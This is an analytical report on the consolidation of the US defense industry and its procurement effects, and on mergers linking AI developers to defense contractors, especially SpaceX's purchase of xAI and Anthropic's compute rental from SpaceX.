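Mullins, a former adviser to the deputy secretary of defense, argues that the industry would have consolidated even without the dinner. Foreign competition had already taken much of its commercial business. In 1981, for example, the Reagan administration ended a subsidy that had helped American shipyards compete abroad, and by 1985 the military accounted for 93 percent of their work. One study she cites estimated that the number of companies supplying key defense sectors fell by two-thirds between 1982 and 1987, while military budgets were still high. In 1992 a senior official in the Bush administration told executives that mergers were inevitable.

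She also draws on two statistical studies. Nayantara Hensel found that defense mergers tracked mergers in the wider economy more closely than they tracked defense spending. Ryan Brady and Victoria Greenfield built on that work and concluded that the industry would have consolidated even without the department's approval.

The department's 2022 report puts more weight on budgets. It cites a study in which defense mergers averaged $10 billion to $11 billion a year when spending was falling, and $4.5 billion a year during the nine years of growth after the September 11 attacks. The timing suggests that the policy also mattered somewhat, because the share of contracts going to the five largest companies had been roughly flat for nine years when it began to climb rapidly in 1994. Mullins accepts that the department may have sped up the mergers and helped some of them avoid warranted antitrust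 challenges. His account is probably the fairest, and it implies that the government's permission mattered more than its money.

### Less competition, but no clear rise in cost

The most careful study of how the mergers affected procurement is Carril and Duggan's *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (2020). It divides the Defense Department's purchases into 97 markets, such as guided missiles or construction, and follows each from 1985 to 2001 using 4.3 million contract records.

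A market may become concentrated because one company invents something better, so simply comparing concentrated and competitive markets would mislead. Carril and Duggan therefore used only the increase in concentration that four large mergers would mechanically have produced. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of every company's squared market share. When companies with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by (*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*.

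The same merger can raise concentration in one market and barely change it in another. Before they combined, Lockheed had about 21.6 percent of guided missile contracts and Martin Marietta had 4.9 percent, so the predicted increase in concentration was 2 × 0.216 × 0.049, or about 0.02. In the market for guns and similar weapons, Martin Marietta had 20.7 percent and Lockheed had almost nothing, so the predicted increase was close to zero. If the mergers changed procurement, the change should appear in missiles but not in guns.

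Competition fell in markets where the merging companies overlapped. A merger between two companies that each held 10 percent of a market would raise its concentration index by 0.02. An increase of that size raised the share of money awarded without competition or after a single bid by about 7 percentage points, from an average of 42 percent. It also moved about 5 percentage points of spending from fixed-price to cost-plus contracts, which reimburse a company's costs and add a fee. This was a large shift, since cost-plus contracts averaged only 15 percent of spending.

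If companies merged because they expected competition to weaken anyway, it should also have weakened in the markets where Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman overlapped, even though their merger failed. Carril and Duggan found no sign of this. They also made up mergers at random to see how often chance would produce results as strong as theirs. It did so about 4 percent of the time for competition and nearly 8 percent for contract type, which makes the second finding less secure.

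One study of defense industry consolidation found no significant effect on cost. Spending fell, if anything, in the markets that became more concentrated. Among 194 major weapons programs, those whose contractors had merged cost 1 to 2 percent more than expected, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The study infers that the government's power as the main or only customer kept contractors from using their stronger market position to raise prices, since a company that overcharges on one program has to return to the same buyer for the next.

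This is good evidence against the simplest complaint, that mergers quickly made weapons more expensive, but it has gaps. The contract records omit the number of units the department bought, so the economists could not calculate prices directly. If mergers let the remaining competitors charge more too, comparing merged companies with their rivals would miss the effect. The data also end in 2001, just as budgets began to rise steeply.

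The explanation may not apply to AI. A missile maker can sell to almost nobody but the department, while a frontier developer earns most of its money from businesses and consumers. The department would therefore have less power over a frontier developer's prices if the number of developers fell.

### Innovation and new entrants

Contractors can keep prices steady and still fall behind technically. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* compares the patents of the six largest defense contractors, and of every company they had acquired, with other companies' patents in the same technologies. When patents are weighted by how often later patents cited them, the contractors produced about 15 percent more innovation than their peers in 1976 and 15 percent less by 2019. The 2019 gap grows to 40 percent if the contractors' citations of their own patents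 are excluded. The decline coincided with the mergers, but the comparison cannot show that mergers caused it. Patents are also an imperfect measure because the industry keeps some of its best work secret.

There is stronger evidence about one remedy, the "open" competitions that the Air Force added to its Small Business Innovation Research program in 2018. The program gives research awards to small companies. Its traditional competitions asked for something specific, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. In the open competitions, a company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need.

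*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared companies that narrowly won an award with companies that narrowly lost. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and their combined ranking decided who won, so companies just above and just below the cutoff should have been similar. The main sample had 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award before.

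Winning an open award raised a company's chance of later getting an ordinary defense contract by 11.4 percentage points, about 69 percent above the average. It also raised the chance of attracting venture capital by 12 points and of getting a patent by 8.9 points. A conventional award had none of these effects, but it did make a company more likely to win another research award, which is how some small firms came to rely on the program for funding without supplying much that the military used.

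Open competitions attracted younger companies, many from places like Silicon Valley, so the results might reflect better applicants. The researchers checked this in several ways, and open awards still worked better, including among the 507 companies that had applied to both kinds of competition. One of the researchers, Jason Rathje, worked for the Air Force, but the comparison around the cutoff leaves little room for favorable judgment calls.

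Anduril, a military technology startup founded in 2017, won its first federal contract through an open competition in 2019. By the end of 2023 it had at least $756 million in defense contracts, and in 2024 the Air Force chose it over Boeing and Lockheed Martin as one of two companies to build a new combat drone. Anduril is exceptional, and its founders had money and connections that most applicants lack. Still, the study suggests that the department can create competition by changing how it asks for proposals, at least for products that a startup can afford to develop. This approach is less useful in submarine construction, where a suitable shipyard costs billions of dollars (Heritage Foundation 2022).

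### Who reviews a defense merger

The Department of Defense cannot block a merger between two of its suppliers. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the antitrust laws, and the Department of Defense advises them. CFIUS has a role only if the buyer is foreign.

Companies must notify the antitrust agencies of deals above a certain size, $111.4 million in 2023, and then generally wait 30 days. If the deal affects the military, the agencies may ask the Department of Defense for its view, usually within two weeks. The agencies can then let the deal proceed or demand more information, which extends the wait. If they find a problem, they can negotiate a remedy or go to court to stop the merger. A structural remedy requires the company to sell part of the business, while a behavioral remedy restricts its conduct instead, for example with a firewall that stops one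 division from seeing what another learns about a competitor.

Defense officials who advise on mergers work with limited information. The antitrust agencies collect sales data and research plans from the merging companies, but confidentiality laws prevent them from sharing much of it. According to GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2023), defense officials therefore lacked complete market share data and could not calculate the concentration index that Carril and Duggan used. The antitrust agencies consider national security only when they can link it to a loss of competition, and department policy tells defense officials to assess it separately. Defense officials did not do so in any of the nine reviews that GAO examined closely, and they told GAO that they treated every other risk as a potential security risk.

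The Department of Defense assessed about 40 mergers a year between 2018 and 2022. Its last published estimate of the total, from a report on fiscal year 2017, was about 400 defense mergers a year. The office responsible for the assessments had two or three employees. GAO found that the office had not assessed at least 17 deals large enough to require notification, probably because it did not know about them or because nobody asked it to review them.

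The Defense Department usually stops monitoring a merger after it closes. Its policy did not require officials to check whether the risks they had predicted came true. Roll Call's *Lawmakers urge DOD to play larger role in scrutinizing mergers* (2024) reports that the department monitored the effects only when the antitrust agencies asked, which had happened twice in a decade. The department accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, including one to require monitoring. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative John Garamendi also pressed it to be more open about its assessments, since the public cannot otherwise tell whether officials foresaw a problem.

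### Two bids for a rocket motor maker

Solid rocket motors power most tactical missiles and America's land-based nuclear missiles. By 2018 two American companies, Orbital ATK and Aerojet Rocketdyne, dominated the business. Competing missile makers had to buy from one of them and share design details with it.

Northrop Grumman, which also builds missile systems, agreed to buy Orbital ATK for $7.8 billion. In June 2018 the FTC allowed the purchase with behavioral conditions. Northrop had to sell motors to competing missile makers without discriminating against them and put a firewall between its motor business and the rest of the company. The Department of Defense would appoint a compliance officer to oversee the arrangement.

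The conditions faced their first serious test within about a year. In July 2019 Boeing withdrew from a competition with Northrop to build a new intercontinental missile, complaining that Northrop's control of rocket motors gave it an unfair advantage. Boeing had an interest in blaming its rival, so its complaint does not prove that the firewall failed. Northrop disclosed that the FTC was looking into its compliance, but the commission has announced no violation. Still, the conditions were supposed to keep competitors in the market, and Boeing's withdrawal left Northrop as the only bidder for the $13.3 billion development contract it won in September 2020.

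Lockheed Martin announced in December 2020 that it would buy Aerojet for $4.4 billion, and also offered to keep supplying its rivals. This time the FTC sued, in January 2022, arguing that Lockheed could use its control of the motors to weaken other missile makers. Lockheed abandoned the bid the next month. The FTC had reason to be stricter because Aerojet was the last large independent supplier of the motors. The Heritage Foundation cited the case among its concerns about the Biden administration's role in defense competition. The FTC did not object when L3Harris bought Aerojet for $4.7 billion in 2023. L3Harris was a defense electronics company that did not compete with Lockheed and Raytheon in building complete missiles.

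An order like Northrop's works only if somebody enforces it, and it requires rivals to trust a supplier that would gain from their failure. Blocking a deal needs no supervision afterwards, although it can leave a weak company without a buyer. Because the department rarely follows up on mergers, conditions on conduct are riskier in this industry than in one with an attentive customer.

### Preserved capacity or a captive buyer

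Defenders of the 1990s policy argue that the alternative would have been worse, because the department could not fill every factory and contractors would have charged it for the empty ones. Perry wanted to save research teams and production lines that might have disappeared in a series of bankruptcies. This account fits with GAO's finding that operating costs fell and with the fact that Carril and Duggan did not find higher prices.

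Critics say that the department ended up with suppliers it depended on too much to punish. An article in War on the Rocks argues that when one prime contractor owns a whole program, the government has to keep buying from it and becomes "perpetually captive" to its demands. According to the department's figures, it awarded about 54 percent of its contract money competitively in the ten years to 2021, but usually only 15 to 40 percent for major weapons and equipment. Part of that gap is unavoidable, since only the company that designed an aircraft can easily supply more of them.

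In 2024 the estimated cost of Northrop's missile program, now called Sentinel, rose 81 percent, to about $141 billion. The Defense Department certified that the program should continue because it saw no acceptable alternative. Officials attributed most of the increase to silos and launch centers, so a second bidder might not have prevented it. But if a second company had had a finished design, the department could have threatened to replace Northrop.

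Mullins warns against blaming mergers for everything, including the shortage of ammunition factories. Between 1990 and 2001, the number of government ammunition facilities fell from 28 to 13, and contractor-run facilities fell from 163 to 69. She attributes the decline mainly to decades of contracts that rewarded low cost and paid nothing for spare capacity. Her argument is persuasive for munitions, but it does not explain the drop in competition that Carril and Duggan measured in markets where merging companies overlapped.

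The two accounts mostly describe different periods. Mergers saved money while budgets were falling, but the loss of competitors mattered more once the department wanted to expand or to replace a contractor that performed badly. Officials in 1993 had good reason to worry about falling budgets, but they did not prepare for the loss of competitors.

### Policy since 2025

The second Trump administration has focused on changing how the department buys. In March 2025 Hegseth told it to favor faster, more commercial methods for buying software, and an executive order in April extended that preference to defense purchasing generally. In November he announced a wider overhaul that included keeping at least two qualified sources for critical parts of a program through initial production. That would directly address the problem of captive programs, though paying two companies to develop the same component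 costs more at the start.

The small business research program's legal authority lapsed at the end of September 2025, which stopped new awards until Congress renewed it the following spring. Clouse (2026), in *AFWERX, SpaceWERX open new SBIR/STTR solicitations following reauthorization*, reports that the program now runs through fiscal year 2031 and that the Air Force has reopened its competitions. A half-year gap is hard on the young companies that open competitions attract, because they often have no other government income.

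In January 2026 Trump also ordered the department to identify large contractors that performed poorly while buying back their own shares, and to write limits on buybacks and dividends into future contracts. The threat of these limits is credible only if the department can do without a contractor that refuses them.

Merger control has changed less. The department still advises the antitrust agencies, which make the decisions. In December 2025 the FTC let Boeing buy Spirit AeroSystems, which makes aircraft bodies, on condition that Boeing sell the operations that supply Airbus and continue to supply competing makers of military aircraft. The second condition resembles the one the FTC imposed on Northrop in 2018 and will need the same kind of supervision.

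In January 2026 the department also announced a $1 billion investment in L3Harris's rocket motor business, which L3Harris had built around Aerojet and planned to list as a separate company. The money should expand production of a scarce component. But the department is also paying newer companies, including Anduril, to make rocket motors, and the investment would give it a financial interest in one of the suppliers it chooses among.

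## Mergers that join AI developers to defense contractors

In February 2026 SpaceX, which launches most large American military satellites and runs the Starlink satellite internet service, bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Unlike the contractors that merged in the 1990s, which mostly sold similar weapons to the same buyer, the two companies were in different businesses. The merger is by far the largest between a defense contractor and a frontier developer, and SpaceX's later stock market listing made many of its details public.

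### SpaceX buys xAI

Elon Musk, who controlled both SpaceX and xAI, announced their merger on February 2. *Dallas Dealmaker Co-Leads Earth-Shattering $1.25T SpaceX Merger* (Philyaw and Curriden, 2026) reported that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. xAI's shareholders therefore received about a fifth of the combined company. Each xAI share became 0.1433 SpaceX shares, according to The Race to the Bottom's *SpaceX & xAI*.

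xAI had bought the social network X in March 2025, so SpaceX acquired that too. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists xAI's parent company as X.AI Holdings LLC, a separate legal entity beneath SpaceX. SpaceX manages Grok, X and the data centers together as its AI segment, which also sells a version of Grok to government agencies.

Musk was on both sides of the deal, so independent parties did not negotiate the price. A commentary on JD Supra, a legal analysis website, compared the deal to Tesla's 2016 purchase of SolarCity, a solar company whose largest shareholder was Musk. Tesla shareholders sued over that purchase and eventually lost.

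SpaceX's 2025 results, restated as if it had owned xAI all year, show how different the businesses were:

| 2025, billions of dollars | Space | Connectivity (mainly Starlink) | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.1 | 11.4 | 3.2 |
| Operating profit or loss | −0.7 | 4.4 | −6.4 |
| Capital spending | 3.8 | 4.2 | 12.7 |

### Cursor, the stock market listing and Musk's votes

An April 2026 agreement gave SpaceX the right to buy Anysphere, the company behind the AI coding tool Cursor, for $60 billion in SpaceX shares, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, an amended prospectus from June. SpaceX would owe $10 billion in fees if it gave up that right, which made the option close to a commitment. In August, SatNews' *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition* (2026) reported that SpaceX was completing the regulatory steps needed to close the purchase.

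SpaceX expects to improve Grok with data on how programmers use Cursor. Cursor also offers its users models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the purchase gives SpaceX a sales channel that its competitors use.

SpaceX announced that its registration took effect on June 11, and its shares began trading that month. At the expected price of $135 a share, the company was worth about $1.77 trillion. SpaceX planned to spend the proceeds on AI computing, rockets and satellites.

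After the sale, Musk owned about 46 percent of the shares but held about 82 percent of the votes, because each of his Class B shares carries ten votes. Class B shareholders also elect a majority of the board. Stock exchange rules do not require a company controlled in this way to have a majority of independent directors, but its audit committee must be independent. SpaceX signed the White House Accord, which calls for an independent board committee to receive safety reports, but Musk can remove most of the directors who might sit on that committee.

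The same voting structure limits foreign influence. A sovereign fund that bought 15 percent of SpaceX's shares on the stock market, all of them Class A, would have about 3 percent of the votes and could not elect a director. SpaceX would have to report the stake to DCSA, which might require only a board resolution in response. Founders usually adopt such share classes to keep control from investors in general, and nothing public suggests that SpaceX chose its structure for security reasons.

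### The evidence on motive

Musk justified the merger by arguing that data centers on Earth could not get enough energy "without imposing hardship on communities and the environment", according to Philyaw and Curriden. Berg (2026), in *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*, described the purchase as a bid to launch data centers into space.

SpaceX's filings give this reason some support. The company plans to begin launching computing satellites as early as 2028, and estimates that solar panels in orbit can produce more than five times as much energy per unit of area as panels on the ground. About 302 million of Musk's restricted shares vest only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and builds data centers beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. The company's present data centers draw about one gigawatt, a hundred-thousandth of that.

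Still, the plan to run AI computing in orbit does not explain why the companies had to merge, or why they did so in February 2026. SpaceX launches satellites for many customers under contract and could have done the same for xAI. It also warned investors that nobody has run AI computing in orbit, and that the plan makes economic sense at scale only if Starship, its largest rocket, becomes fully reusable.

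Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) offered a different explanation. It described xAI as having billions of dollars of debt and too little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses. The accounts fit this explanation well. In the first three months of 2026, SpaceX's AI segment lost $2.5 billion and accounted for $7.7 billion of the company's $10.1 billion in capital spending.

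Access to capital is the best-supported motive for the merger of SpaceX and xAI. xAI was spending far more than it earned, while SpaceX had Starlink's profits and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Calling the merger a rescue may be too strong, however, because xAI had raised $20 billion from investors a month earlier.

Musk may also have wanted the protection that comes from being indispensable to the military. In June 2025, during a public quarrel, Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were too important to end. In 2025 SpaceX launched 11 of the government's 12 medium and heavy national security missions and all five American crew and cargo flights to the International Space Station.

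That episode is good evidence that SpaceX's rockets protect its rocket business, but little evidence that they protect Grok, because the government could stop using Grok and still buy launches. xAI also did not need the merger to become a defense supplier, since it had already won a defense award worth up to $200 million in July 2025. No public document lists protection as a purpose of the merger, so that purpose remains an inference.

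xAI also remains subject to AI laws after the merger. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reported that SpaceX named the EU AI Act, California's frontier-AI law and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act as risks to the business. Ireland's data protection regulator opened a large inquiry into Grok the month of the merger.

SpaceX now faces more risk in some ways. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's assets in the country over a dispute with X, which SpaceX did not yet own. Now that it does, a foreign court with a complaint about X or Grok has a stronger reason to pursue Starlink. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* also reports SpaceX's warning that foreign governments and commercial customers may avoid a supplier they see as closely aligned with the American military.

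### Which authorities reviewed the merger

Companies must normally notify the antitrust agencies before a large merger, but the rules exempt a deal in which the same person controls both sides. Under these rules, a person controls a company by holding at least half of the votes or the right to appoint at least half of the directors. An article by Consilium Law suggested that the exemption covered SpaceX and xAI. The article is a weak source on its own, but it is consistent with SpaceX's filings, which describe the two companies as "entities under common control".

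Tesla, Musk's car company, had invested about $2 billion in xAI in January 2026 and wanted to convert that stake into SpaceX shares. The exemption did not apply because Musk holds only about a fifth of Tesla's votes. *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Equity After FTC Clearance* (Munene) reports that the Federal Trade Commission's March 11 notice listed Musk as the seller and SpaceX as the acquired company, and ended the waiting period early. The agencies therefore reviewed this small share swap, but probably never received a filing for the $250 billion merger that made it necessary.

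Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) explains that the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, and the agencies can challenge a merger even if it was exempt from filing. The JD Supra commentary called an antitrust investigation "a must" because SpaceX already has its own rockets, satellite network and AI models. Neither agency has announced an investigation.

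| Review | When it applies | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust filing | Large deals between separately controlled companies | No filing for the merger, which was probably exempt. Tesla's share swap cleared in March 2026 |
| Department of Defense merger assessment | Usually when the antitrust agencies ask | None |
| CFIUS | A foreign person gains control, or certain rights in a sensitive business | None, though filings are confidential |
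| Facility clearance | A cleared company changes its ownership or may come under FOCI | Nothing, because DCSA does not publish such reports |

CFIUS would normally have had no role in SpaceX's purchase of xAI, because Musk controlled both companies and both were American. The possible exception was xAI's foreign shareholders, who received SpaceX shares. The committee had no jurisdiction over such small stakes unless they came with a board seat, access to private technical information or a say in important decisions.

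SpaceX would have had to tell DCSA about changes in ownership or in the managers who hold clearances. It warned in its prospectus that it could lose classified contracts without facility clearances. The merger may make it easier for xAI to get a clearance, because its new parent already has one. xAI would still need its own clearance to do classified work in its own name.

### Foreign shareholders and the senators' letter

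Three days after Musk announced the merger, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about SpaceX's Chinese shareholders. *Warren, Kim Warn That Undisclosed Investments in SpaceX by Chinese Interests* (2026), from Warren's office, sets out their case. ProPublica had reported in March 2025 that Chinese investors were secretly putting tens of millions of dollars into the company. An investor close to SpaceX's leadership testified that he had several times sent money from China through the Caribbean to buy shares. Other reports suggested that some Chinese investors held shares directly and appeared on the company's list of shareholders.

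The senators asked whether the department knew how much Chinese money was in SpaceX, how its contracts fit the administration's investment policy, and what national security reviews the government had carried out. They requested answers by February 18. It is unclear whether Hegseth replied.

The sums were small, since $50 million would be 0.005 percent of a company worth $1 trillion. The senators also acknowledged that there was no public sign that the Chinese investors could influence SpaceX's decisions. Their stronger argument was that an investor might learn details of SpaceX's contracts or suppliers that outsiders could not, because the company was still private. Concealment also matters in itself, because DCSA and CFIUS rely heavily on what companies report.

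The Qatar Investment Authority and MGX, the Abu Dhabi firm that owns part of TikTok's American venture, both invested in xAI's January funding round. If they kept their shares, the merger made them part-owners of one of the Department of Defense's most important suppliers.

The merger reduced the percentage stakes of xAI's investors. A foreign fund with 10 percent of xAI would have received about 2 percent of the combined company. If xAI had sought a clearance before the merger, it would have had to report that fund to DCSA because the stake was over the 5 percent threshold. After the merger, the stake would be below the threshold even though the fund had sold no shares. A developer whose foreign investors raise concerns could therefore reduce its FOCI problem by merging with a larger, mostly American-owned contractor. There is no evidence that xAI merged for this reason, and DCSA would still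 consider any side agreement that gave the fund special rights.

The senators had noted that, as a private company, SpaceX had significant control over who bought its shares. Since its stock market listing, it can no longer choose who buys its ordinary shares. But anyone who acquires more than 5 percent of a listed class of voting shares must disclose it publicly, and ordinary shareholders get only the information that the company publishes. Someone could still use an offshore company to buy a few million dollars' worth of shares without being identified.

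### A Tesla merger would involve more governments

In October, Musk raised the possibility of merging SpaceX with Tesla. By December 1, the companies were advancing talks on an all-share deal, according to SatNews' *SpaceX and Tesla Advance All-Stock Merger Talks Amid AI and Chip Push* (2026). They already cooperate on Terafab, a planned chip factory, and on software agents.

A SpaceX-Tesla merger would face reviews that the xAI deal probably avoided, because Musk does not control Tesla under the antitrust rules. A former Justice Department official told Gold (2026), in *SpaceX-Tesla merger could face antitrust scrutiny*, that the antitrust risks were real, although regulators often see mergers between suppliers and customers as good for competition. Ehsan (2026), in *Texas’ Next Attorney General Vows “Tremendous Scrutiny” of a Tesla–SpaceX Merger*, reported that a 1983 state law could also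 let the incoming attorney general of Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, slow the deal.

The more unusual problem is that a merger of SpaceX and Tesla may need approval from the EU and China, as Dina (2026) reported in *SpaceX-Tesla merger may need a 20% premium and EU and China clearance*. Tesla builds cars in Shanghai and sells a large share of its vehicles in China. Chinese officials could therefore delay the merger or attach conditions to it, even though it involves the American military's main launch company and a frontier developer. China made Meta give up Manus, a Singaporean company, and Tesla's factory would give Chinese officials more leverage than they had in that case.

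The merger would also complicate SpaceX's relations with DCSA. The FOCI questionnaire covers foreign revenue and debt, and Tesla has borrowed from Chinese banks. Warren and Kim had already noted that Trump reportedly kept Musk out of a classified briefing on China because of Musk's business there. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, estimates that Musk would have about 74 percent of the combined company's votes if SpaceX's ten-vote shares survived the deal. That would still prevent foreign shareholders from outvoting him, but it would not reduce a foreign government's leverage over his factories.

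### Influence without a merger

A company can gain much of what a merger offers without buying control. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent nonvoting stake in Scale AI, which prepares data that developers use to train models. Scale was also a defense contractor, and in March 2025 it had won a contract to build Thunderforge, a system that uses AI agents to help military staff plan operations.

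The deal avoided most of the rules that might have led to a review. American antitrust law requires companies to report purchases of voting shares, but these shares were nonvoting. CFIUS and FOCI rules did not apply because Meta is American. The agencies could still have investigated, but the companies did not have to file first.

Meta gained influence over Scale by means other than votes. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's work on advanced AI and kept a seat on Scale's board. Google and OpenAI, both Scale customers, moved to wind down their work with the company. Evidently, they did not think Meta's lack of votes would keep their research plans safe from it. Cerebras had also relied on nonvoting shares to make a foreign investor look passive. The Scale deal suggests that regulators can better judge an investor's influence if they consider staff moves and customer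 departures as well as voting rights.

Contracts can link AI developers to defense contractors with even less paperwork. OpenAI agreed in December 2024 to work with Anduril on defenses against drones, and the French developer Mistral announced a partnership with Helsing, a German defense company, in February 2025. Neither developer had to take on its partner's debts, clearances or foreign regulators. A partnership is also easier to end than a merger, which helps a developer whose staff object to military work but leaves the military less certain of its supply.

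Press reports in 2026 described a plan to combine Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, with Aleph Alpha, a German one. Both sell mainly to companies and governments that want an alternative to the largest American suppliers, and neither is a major arms manufacturer. The merger would still raise security questions. Germany requires buyers from outside the European Union to notify the government before acquiring 20 percent or more of the votes in companies that develop certain kinds of AI. Canadian buyers are not exempt, even though Canada is a military ally.

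### How far the defense comparison holds

Unlike the mergers of the 1990s, SpaceX's merger with xAI did not remove a competitor, because SpaceX had not sold frontier models. By Carril and Duggan's measure, the predicted increase in concentration in the frontier model market is therefore zero. The Department of Defense can still choose among OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified work. When it excluded Anthropic, it reached an agreement with a replacement within hours. It could not have replaced a maker of submarines or nuclear missiles that quickly.

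AI developers also rely more on commercial sales than traditional contractors do. About 73 percent of Lockheed Martin's sales in 2024 went to the American government. At SpaceX the federal share was roughly a fifth in 2025, even before its AI business had grown to its present size. Commercial revenue protects a developer from cuts in the military budget, but it also weakens the government's influence over it. Carril and Duggan thought contractors kept their prices down because they needed repeat business from the same customer. SpaceX, with more than ten million Starlink subscribers, depends less on repeat business from the government.

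In space launch, by contrast, the government depends on SpaceX because it has few alternatives. The merger gives SpaceX a new use for its rockets, launching AI data centers, that competes with government launches. SpaceX told investors that to reach its goals for computing in orbit, "we may prioritize our own launch payloads over additional U.S. government contracts". Some launch contracts are already signed, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put its own satellites first. But before the merger, SpaceX had much less reason to turn down a military launch in favor of an AI data center. SpaceX's statement to investors is the clearest evidence in the filings that joining an AI developer to a defense contractor could make the contractor less reliable.

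The other worry that carries over from the defense industry is that a merged company could control inputs its competitors need. Northrop's purchase of a rocket motor maker left competing missile companies dependent on a rival for motors, and SpaceX, xAI's parent, could gain a similar position if computing in orbit works. SpaceX has launched more than 80 percent of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023, so another AI developer that wanted computing satellites might have to buy launches from it. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) described the merger as a serious challenge to both companies.

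SpaceX is much less dominant on the ground. It buys its AI chips from outside suppliers through individual purchase orders, without long-term contracts, and it admits that Terafab may not succeed. Nvidia has more power over AI inputs than SpaceX does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can also rent or build data centers without Musk's help.

The defense industry consolidated while its main customer was cutting budgets, whereas AI companies are still raising record sums. According to Parekh, Anthropic's share sale in November was the largest ever. If investors lost confidence, developers that cannot cover their costs might have to find buyers, and contractors with steady government income would be among the companies able to afford them. Officials would then face the same choice as their predecessors in 1993, and the habit of letting mergers through without an assessment would do more harm.

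### Anthropic as SpaceX's customer

Anthropic already depends on a competitor for computing capacity. In May 2026 it agreed to rent about 325,000 Nvidia chips at Colossus and Colossus II, the data centers in and around Memphis that SpaceX acquired with xAI. The fee is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, after a lower rate in the first two months. The full rate comes to $15 billion a year, almost five times the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's AI segment.

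The contract was possible partly because Judge Rita Lin had blocked Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic. The ban would have prevented SpaceX, a military contractor, from renting chips to Anthropic.

After the first three months, either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. SpaceX told investors that this lets it take back the capacity for its own projects if needed. If SpaceX did so, Anthropic would have three months to move a large amount of work elsewhere, perhaps just as Grok was catching up with Claude. Anthropic has other suppliers, including Amazon and Google, so it could keep operating without Colossus, though more slowly.

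SpaceX would also be worse off, because it has built much more computing capacity than xAI currently uses and few customers can pay for that much at once. It warned investors that some of its computing customers rely on outside capital to pay their bills, which suggests that it needs the revenue.

FTC conditions protected the missile makers that had to buy rocket motors from Northrop, but Anthropic has only its contract. Under the agreement, Anthropic still owns its models and data, but the competitor that owns the building could still learn how busy Anthropic is, when it starts a large training run, or what kind of work it is doing. Preventing that depends on encryption, access controls, and Anthropic's ability to detect a breach inside its competitor's building.
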